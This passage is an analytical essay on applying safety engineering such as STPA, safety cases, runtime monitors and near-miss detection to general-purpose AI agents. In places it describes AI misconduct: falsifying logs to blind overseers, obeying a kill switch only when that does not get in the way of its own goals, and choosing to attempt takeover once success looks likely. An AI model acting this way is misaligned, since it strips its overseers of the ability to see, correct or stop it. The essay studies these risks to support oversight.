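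The National Academies report also treats learned models as components, and it indicates roughly how much the rest of the system has to contribute. The best image classifier it cites is wrong 3% of the time, which is thirty million times the one-in-a-billion error rate often required of safety-critical systems. Engineers can make up some of the difference with radar and lidar, which still detect an obstacle when the camera software fails to recognise it. An AI that runs a company has no obvious counterpart to radar, because no instrument measures whether a business decision was harmless.

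Rueß and Burton describe a more general way to build such protection. Let *S* be the set of states in which a car is known to be safe, and let *EB* be its automated emergency braking. Engineers try to establish that

*EB*(*S*) ⊆ *S*,

which means that braking from a safe state always leads to a safe state. A conventional monitor checks each action the AI proposes and hands control to a simpler, well-understood controller if the action would be unsafe. The AI can then make mistakes without endangering anyone, at least if the monitor works and the engineers defined *S* correctly. Rueß and Burton think this approach suits only a rather small class of systems, which have a few learned capabilities but little autonomy.

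Most agents sold as general-purpose fall outside that class. The hot dog app is safe because it uses almost none of what its model can do, but a customer who pays for a general agent wants those abilities. One of Snover's readers foresaw this tension between getting full value from the component and constraining it completely.

A coding agent keeps most of its usefulness if it can write any program inside a closed environment but cannot install the program on the company's servers or spend money, because people can decide later what to do with the code. The company-running AI would lose much more under such limits. It needs to sign contracts, pay suppliers and hire people, and these same powers would let it do serious harm. Snover's advice is therefore sound for most of the AI products that companies sell today, but following it means giving up more usefulness as customers hand over more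 of the work.

### Safety engineering in open environments

Some safety engineers don't require a closed list of conditions. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, argues that design is never finished. He wants organisations to watch for anomalies and near misses, which can reveal a new kind of failure before it hurts anyone, and to be ready to resume design when something new appears. The National Academies report recommends a similar "outer loop", in which engineers detect a novelty, work out what it is, collect data on it and retrain the system.

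Engineers defending a system can also search for its failures. Dietterich describes AdvSim, a simulation method that alters the movements of nearby vehicles to try to make a self-driving system crash. It increased collisions by 376%, and retraining the system on the cases it found then reduced them. The search can find a failure only if the simulator includes the relevant conditions.

The loop is weakest at detection. A car may be required to stay at least two metres from pedestrians. If a pedestrian jumps out of its way, the car measures a gap of more than two metres and records no problem. To register the near miss, it would have to estimate what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still. Dietterich considers this kind of near miss unstudied, and he warns that no method is guaranteed to detect every novelty.

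He and a colleague showed why in an experiment. They tested a network that had learned to recognise six classes of pictures on pictures from four unfamiliar classes. Because the network had learned only the features it needed to tell the original six classes apart, it placed some of the new pictures among the familiar ones, so their position did not mark them as new.

For general-purpose models, it is unclear what counts as new. Sinha and colleagues ask what it means for something to lie outside the training data when the data come from the whole internet. They expect that automatic safeguards for a generalist robot may have to be generalists themselves. Christensen and colleagues face a similar regress in a much narrower setting. They exclude neural networks as detectors of unfamiliar conditions, partly because such a detector would need its own operating envelope.

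The second premise therefore describes certification practice better than it describes STPA or Dietterich's continual redesign, neither of which requires a full list of behaviours or a permanent boundary. Both do require someone or something that can recognise a hazard when it arises, which is feasible when a vehicle approaches a pedestrian but much less feasible when an agent is doing unfamiliar work in many fields at once.

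### OpenAI's revised Model Spec

OpenAI has more practice than most companies at specifying how a general-purpose model should behave. Its public Model Spec describes the behaviour it wants, and it published a major revision on 29 October 2026, explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI wants models to judge sensibly when no instruction covers a case, but still to serve what people intend and to accept human oversight. It reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI also dropped much of the detailed style guidance but still expects models to respect firm safety boundaries.

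OpenAI's stated reason for relying on judgement, that nobody can anticipate every case, seems at first to support Byrnes, who gives nearly the same reason for rejecting Achiam's proposal. The Spec warns that a model which follows instructions only literally will fail where people need it most, but also that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces the person's judgement with its own. The model should therefore point out overlooked consequences and ask when it is unsure, but leave the decision to the person.

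The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found less change than the announcement suggests. He reports that the absolute prohibitions are unchanged and that the ranking of whose instructions take priority is essentially the same. The document still consists mainly of rules for action. OpenAI also added several pages about how a model should use context, and a rule against getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden task. That rule closes a loophole of the kind Byrnes worries about, so OpenAI is evidently working on both the letter and the spirit of its prohibitions.

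OpenAI's revision is evidence that a list of behaviours isn't enough for a general-purpose model. It doesn't show that detailed rules are useless, because OpenAI kept many and wrote new ones. It also doesn't test what Achiam asked for in 2022. Much of what the company removed concerned style, although Mowshowitz objects that passages about loving humanity were about more than style. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. An engineer's specification would include error tolerances for hard cases and a way to predict whether the model will stay within them.

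Specifying how a model should behave also doesn't make it behave that way. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec and said it was exploring new training methods. In the meantime, under the Spec, models should support human correction and shutdown, and report signs that oversight has broken down. OpenAI is thus relying on people to catch the cases that neither its rules nor the model's judgement handles well.

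## Whether oversight can hold and learn from accidents

When a model's rules and judgement both fall short, somebody has to notice and step in. In Leveson's control structure, operators, managers, regulators and ultimately the public do this. The third premise of the argument against transfer is that systems safety depends on these people staying in charge and learning from what goes wrong.

### The model as a single block

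A hierarchy works well when people can describe what happens at each level and give instructions there. Suppose a government requires video sites to add captions. A company's directors discuss the law, a manager assigns the work, and an engineer connects speech-recognition software to the site. If a video still has no captions, an investigator can ask at each level what went wrong.

Some alignment researchers admire Leveson's work but doubt that a neural network divides up in this way. It does have some internal hierarchy: in image classifiers, early layers detect edges and later ones detect things like dogs' faces. But researchers have no good vocabulary for the levels inside an advanced model, and no reliable way to control the middle ones. They can alter some internal representations, but for most purposes the model is fairly unitary, and they shape it from outside by changing what training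 rewards.

These researchers expect Leveson's ideas to be more useful for governing AI's effects on society. For example, a government worried that AI will invent dangerous technologies before anyone is ready for them might require AI systems to report important inventions to a committee. The committee could do little if the systems hid their inventions. Alignment would add one basic constraint, that the AI tries to do what its operator wants, and the other controls could build on it.

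This is a sensible division of labour, and it weakens STPA less than it might seem to. Analysts already draw an airline pilot as a single box in the control structure, although nobody can give orders to one part of a pilot's brain. They rely on training, procedures and the pilot's wish to land safely, but they can't assume that an advanced AI system wants a safe outcome.

### When the controlled system acts on its controllers

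Oliver Sourbut worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, where he modelled the risk of losing control of AI, and is now at the Future of Life Foundation. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2026), an essay named after Leveson's book, he recommends her approach but identifies a serious difficulty for it.

In his account, any controller has to sense, understand, decide and act. A company that deploys an AI agent senses the agent's behaviour largely through logs, so false logs would leave the company unable to tell what the agent is doing. A regulator might have good information but too few people to analyse it. The public might understand a danger but lack the economic or political power to act on it.

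Unlike the ethylbenzene at Moerdijk, a capable AI system can act on any level of the structure that is supposed to control it, including government, either because someone directs it to or because it is pursuing a goal nobody intended. Sourbut therefore accepts that this is potentially a security problem. He expects control to be lost through a series of breaches and escalations, with no single decisive moment.

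One of Sourbut's examples is a company that automates its research. The company then needs fewer researchers, so fewer people see what its systems are doing, internal scrutiny weakens, and decisions pass to a small group. He thinks such a group is easier to capture or coerce than a large team, and more likely to make rash decisions. If the group then decides to automate more, the cycle repeats with fewer people watching.

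The number of people who know about a serious problem could greatly affect whether anyone reports it. If each person has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the probability that at least one does is about 99% with a hundred people (1 − 0.95^100) and about 23% with five. Real colleagues influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative.

This cycle could happen even if every AI system does exactly the research its managers want, much like the drift towards risk that Leveson describes in ordinary organisations. Her remedy of monitoring the assumptions behind a design would help. For instance, a company could track how many people independently review each major decision. The remedy is much weaker if an AI is causing the decline deliberately, because the AI may also influence the information the monitors use.

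Sourbut also hopes for "virtuous cycles" in which AI strengthens its overseers. AI could help slow-moving regulators foresee problems, trace which system took an action, or protect people from manipulation. AI agents might stand in for some of the missing whistleblowers, since OpenAI already asks models, in its Model Spec, to report signs that oversight has broken down. But developers could rely on those reports only if they had already aligned the agents fairly well.

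People may be able to control something more capable than they are. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, point out that a chief executive controls an organisation of thousands of people, which is in a sense a superintelligence. Safety engineers have applied STPA to such organisations. Barrett and colleagues concede that AI may differ in its speed and in how far it can scale up deception. Employees also have varied interests, and some will expose a colleague's fraud, whereas thousands of copies of one model may all share the same flaw.

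### Failures that allow no second try

Byrnes's former colleagues could test their part of the Parker Solar Probe against radiation and heat, but not in the sun's corona. It had to work there the first time, and it did. Byrnes expects a similar moment with AGI, when AI systems first get a real opportunity to entrench their own power. If they take it, people may not be able to reverse the result.

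Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue along the same lines in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think that building superintelligent AI with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. *IABIED Book Review* describes the three kinds of engineering they compare it to:

- **Space probes.** Conditions in space always differ somewhat from those in the test chamber, and engineers usually can't repair a probe after launch. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the gap between before and after.
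- **Nuclear reactors.** A chain reaction can outrun its operators, feeds on itself, leaves a narrow margin for error and takes place in a complicated machine.
- **Computer security.** Designers have to guard against intelligent opponents who look for flaws, as well as against ordinary errors.

In a reactor, each generation of neutrons is *k* times as large as the previous one, and operators have to keep *k* very close to 1. If *k* is 1.01, the number of neutrons grows about 21,000-fold over a thousand generations. If *k* is 0.99, it falls to about 1/23,000 of its starting value. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that there could be a similarly narrow margin between a safe AI worker and one that sets off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. This is possible, but there is no agreed equivalent of *k* for AI.

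The reactor comparison also fits poorly with an argument about second tries, because the nuclear industry survived Chernobyl and learned from it. Engineers who lose a probe can also build a better one. The special danger with AI is a failure that kills or disempowers the people who would have learned from it. The engineering comparisons show how hard it is to get something right before it faces real conditions, but they can't show that an AI failure would be that bad.

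One reply is that AI improves gradually, so developers can learn from smaller failures. Byrnes answers with the example of a nuclear weapon that might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb with a tenth of the yield, and then one with a fifth, would not make the full-sized test safe. That is true, but small tests are valuable if physicists have a theory that predicts what the larger bomb will do and can use the tests to check it. Byrnes recommends using tests this way, but his underlying complaint is that nobody has such a theory for AI.

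*A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares implicitly assume a sharp threshold between superintelligent AI and everything before it. If progress is smooth, the first model able to take over would be only slightly more capable than one that developers had already studied.

Its incentives could still be very different. A model that expects a takeover to fail has a reason to behave well whatever its goals, and it loses that reason once it expects to succeed. So good behaviour just below that threshold is weaker evidence of good behaviour above it than smooth progress suggests. A commenter on the non-review accepts that a model with only a 10% chance of success might try anyway if it expected more powerful rivals to appear later. That would give people a warning, but the commenter thinks a model with a 95% chance would still be in a significantly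 new situation.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect any disaster that could serve as a warning to come from an AI much weaker than a superintelligence. "Superintelligences don't give warning shots," they write in *Will there be warning shots?* on the book's website. They add in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, on the same site, that warning signs don't help people who don't know what to do about them.

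Ordinary industries have this problem too. Shell's earlier incidents with the catalyst did not prevent the explosion at Moerdijk.

### Preventing the first accident

Leveson developed STAMP partly because technology was changing too fast for engineers to rely on experience, and because some losses had become too large to tolerate even once. She suggests that at Moerdijk, an indicator that flagged any change in the catalyst could have revealed the growing risk before the explosion. So the third premise is wrong if it means that systems safety needs a disaster before it can work, though the method does need some way to discover that an assumption is false.

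In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology adapts seven of Leveson's lessons to AI and recommends three sources of feedback during operation: audits, investigations of accidents and anomalies, and systems for reporting problems. He warns that organisations may change their behaviour because they know an audit is coming, and that staff stop reporting problems if nobody follows up or if they fear that someone will use the information against them.

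One of his examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The test driver was looking at her phone, and most news coverage focused on her. American accident investigators also identified her role as the probable cause, but they criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and a failure to deal with complacency about automation. The case is particularly relevant to AI oversight because companies often promise that a human will supervise the system, and that human may well stop paying attention if the system nearly always works.

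In a later and more combative paper, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts of the risks of general-purpose AI. He complains that the report treats safety as the reliability of a model's outputs. A facial recognition system can work perfectly and still do great harm if a malicious government uses it against a minority. Flying remains safe even though weather forecasts are often wrong, because crews get updated measurements and train for sudden changes.

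In the same response, Dobbe calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron and advises many safety-critical organisations to use simpler models or no AI at all. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) similarly urge engineers to aim for "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI".

This is good advice for a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool, but it doesn't stop a company from building the general-purpose system that worries Byrnes. Dobbe also admits that it would be naive to think Leveson's methods apply straightforwardly to AI. He thinks they may be most useful for showing when not to use AI.

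High-hazard industries have institutions that can act on that kind of finding. A nuclear company has to present a safety case, and people who did not design the system challenge its argument and evidence. Someone has the authority to halt operation, and engineers keep checking the case against experience once the system is running. AI companies have often asked the public to accept their systems on roughly the basis that the company tested them thoroughly and published a policy about acting responsibly. Few people would accept a new type of reactor, deployed around the world, on that basis.

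Safety cases are probably the best answer proponents have to the no-second-try argument, because they put the burden of proof on the developer, although they don't solve alignment. If a developer couldn't explain why an AI that behaved well in tests would also behave well with real power, a regulator who required a safety case could refuse permission without knowing how to align the AI. This works only if the regulator has the authority to refuse and uses it in time. A decision at public release may come too late if the developer has already given the AI important work inside the company.

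A safety case can also become mere paperwork. After a British Nimrod aircraft crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, the accident report found that the people responsible for assurance had focused on showing the aircraft was safe when they should have looked for unsafe features. Leveson considers this unfortunately typical.

The two camps agree more about standards than their rhetoric suggests. In a passage quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares complain that AI developers' reassurances "are not what engineers sound like when they respect the problem". Byrnes doubts that any existing AI company has the capability, culture or time to engineer AGI rigorously, but he still thinks they need engineers' standards.

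### Evidence from a fertiliser plant and an AI surveillance system

The fertiliser-plant comparison is the best available evidence that STPA can find a flaw before an accident reveals it. An STPA team and a HAZOP team analysed a unit that removes carbon dioxide, and each included people with more than a decade of experience in its own method. Most of the HAZOP team's recommendations concerned matters such as alarms, interlocks and blocked flow. The team missed the requirement that a valve supplying seal gas close when the methanator, another part of the plant, shuts down automatically.

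Both teams found ordinary failures such as blocked valves, but only the STPA team anticipated the corrective actions that followed the fire. According to Leveson, the HAZOP team gave too little attention to missing logic in the automatic controls and to commands that might conflict, as when an operator opens a valve during an automatic shutdown. Familiarity with the plant can't explain the STPA team's success, because the HAZOP team knew it better.

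The result calls for caution, though, because the comparison used a plant where HAZOP had already missed something. That makes it weak evidence about how often STPA would miss what HAZOP catches. John Thomas, who wrote the *STPA Handbook* with Leveson, also appears to be an author of the study. And the plant could not hide its flaws or look for new ones, so for AI the result is most encouraging about the system around the model, such as which warnings reach which people and whether two controllers can give conflicting commands.

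Barrett and colleagues apply STPA to the loss of control of AI itself. They provide a table of prompts to help analysts think of possible causes, and try it on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. In one entry, which involves a kill switch, the AI has goals its designers didn't intend and obeys commands only when they don't interfere with those goals.

STPA has identified an alignment problem here but does not solve it, and Barrett and colleagues explicitly exclude alignment from their work. They also exclude management and regulation, AI controllers, and collusion between agents in different systems, so their analysis does not cover much of what worries Sourbut. Barrett and colleagues call it an open question whether the framework could apply to AGI or superintelligence, and say that no evidence on this can yet exist.

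Barrett and colleagues think that if a superintelligent system were uncontrollable, modelling it could still help designers see that they should not build it. This would be valuable, but it requires an analysis that can distinguish an uncontrollable system from one whose controls merely look adequate.

They cite earlier work in which STPA identified causes of AI failures that less structured methods may miss, but they did not compare their framework with any alternative. Neither Dobbe nor Leveson reports a controlled comparison of hazard analyses on the most capable AI models. Researchers could base one on the fertiliser study. Two teams could analyse the same AI agent with different methods, using only documents that existed before its release. Researchers could then compare the teams' findings with the failures that users and monitors recorded over the following months.
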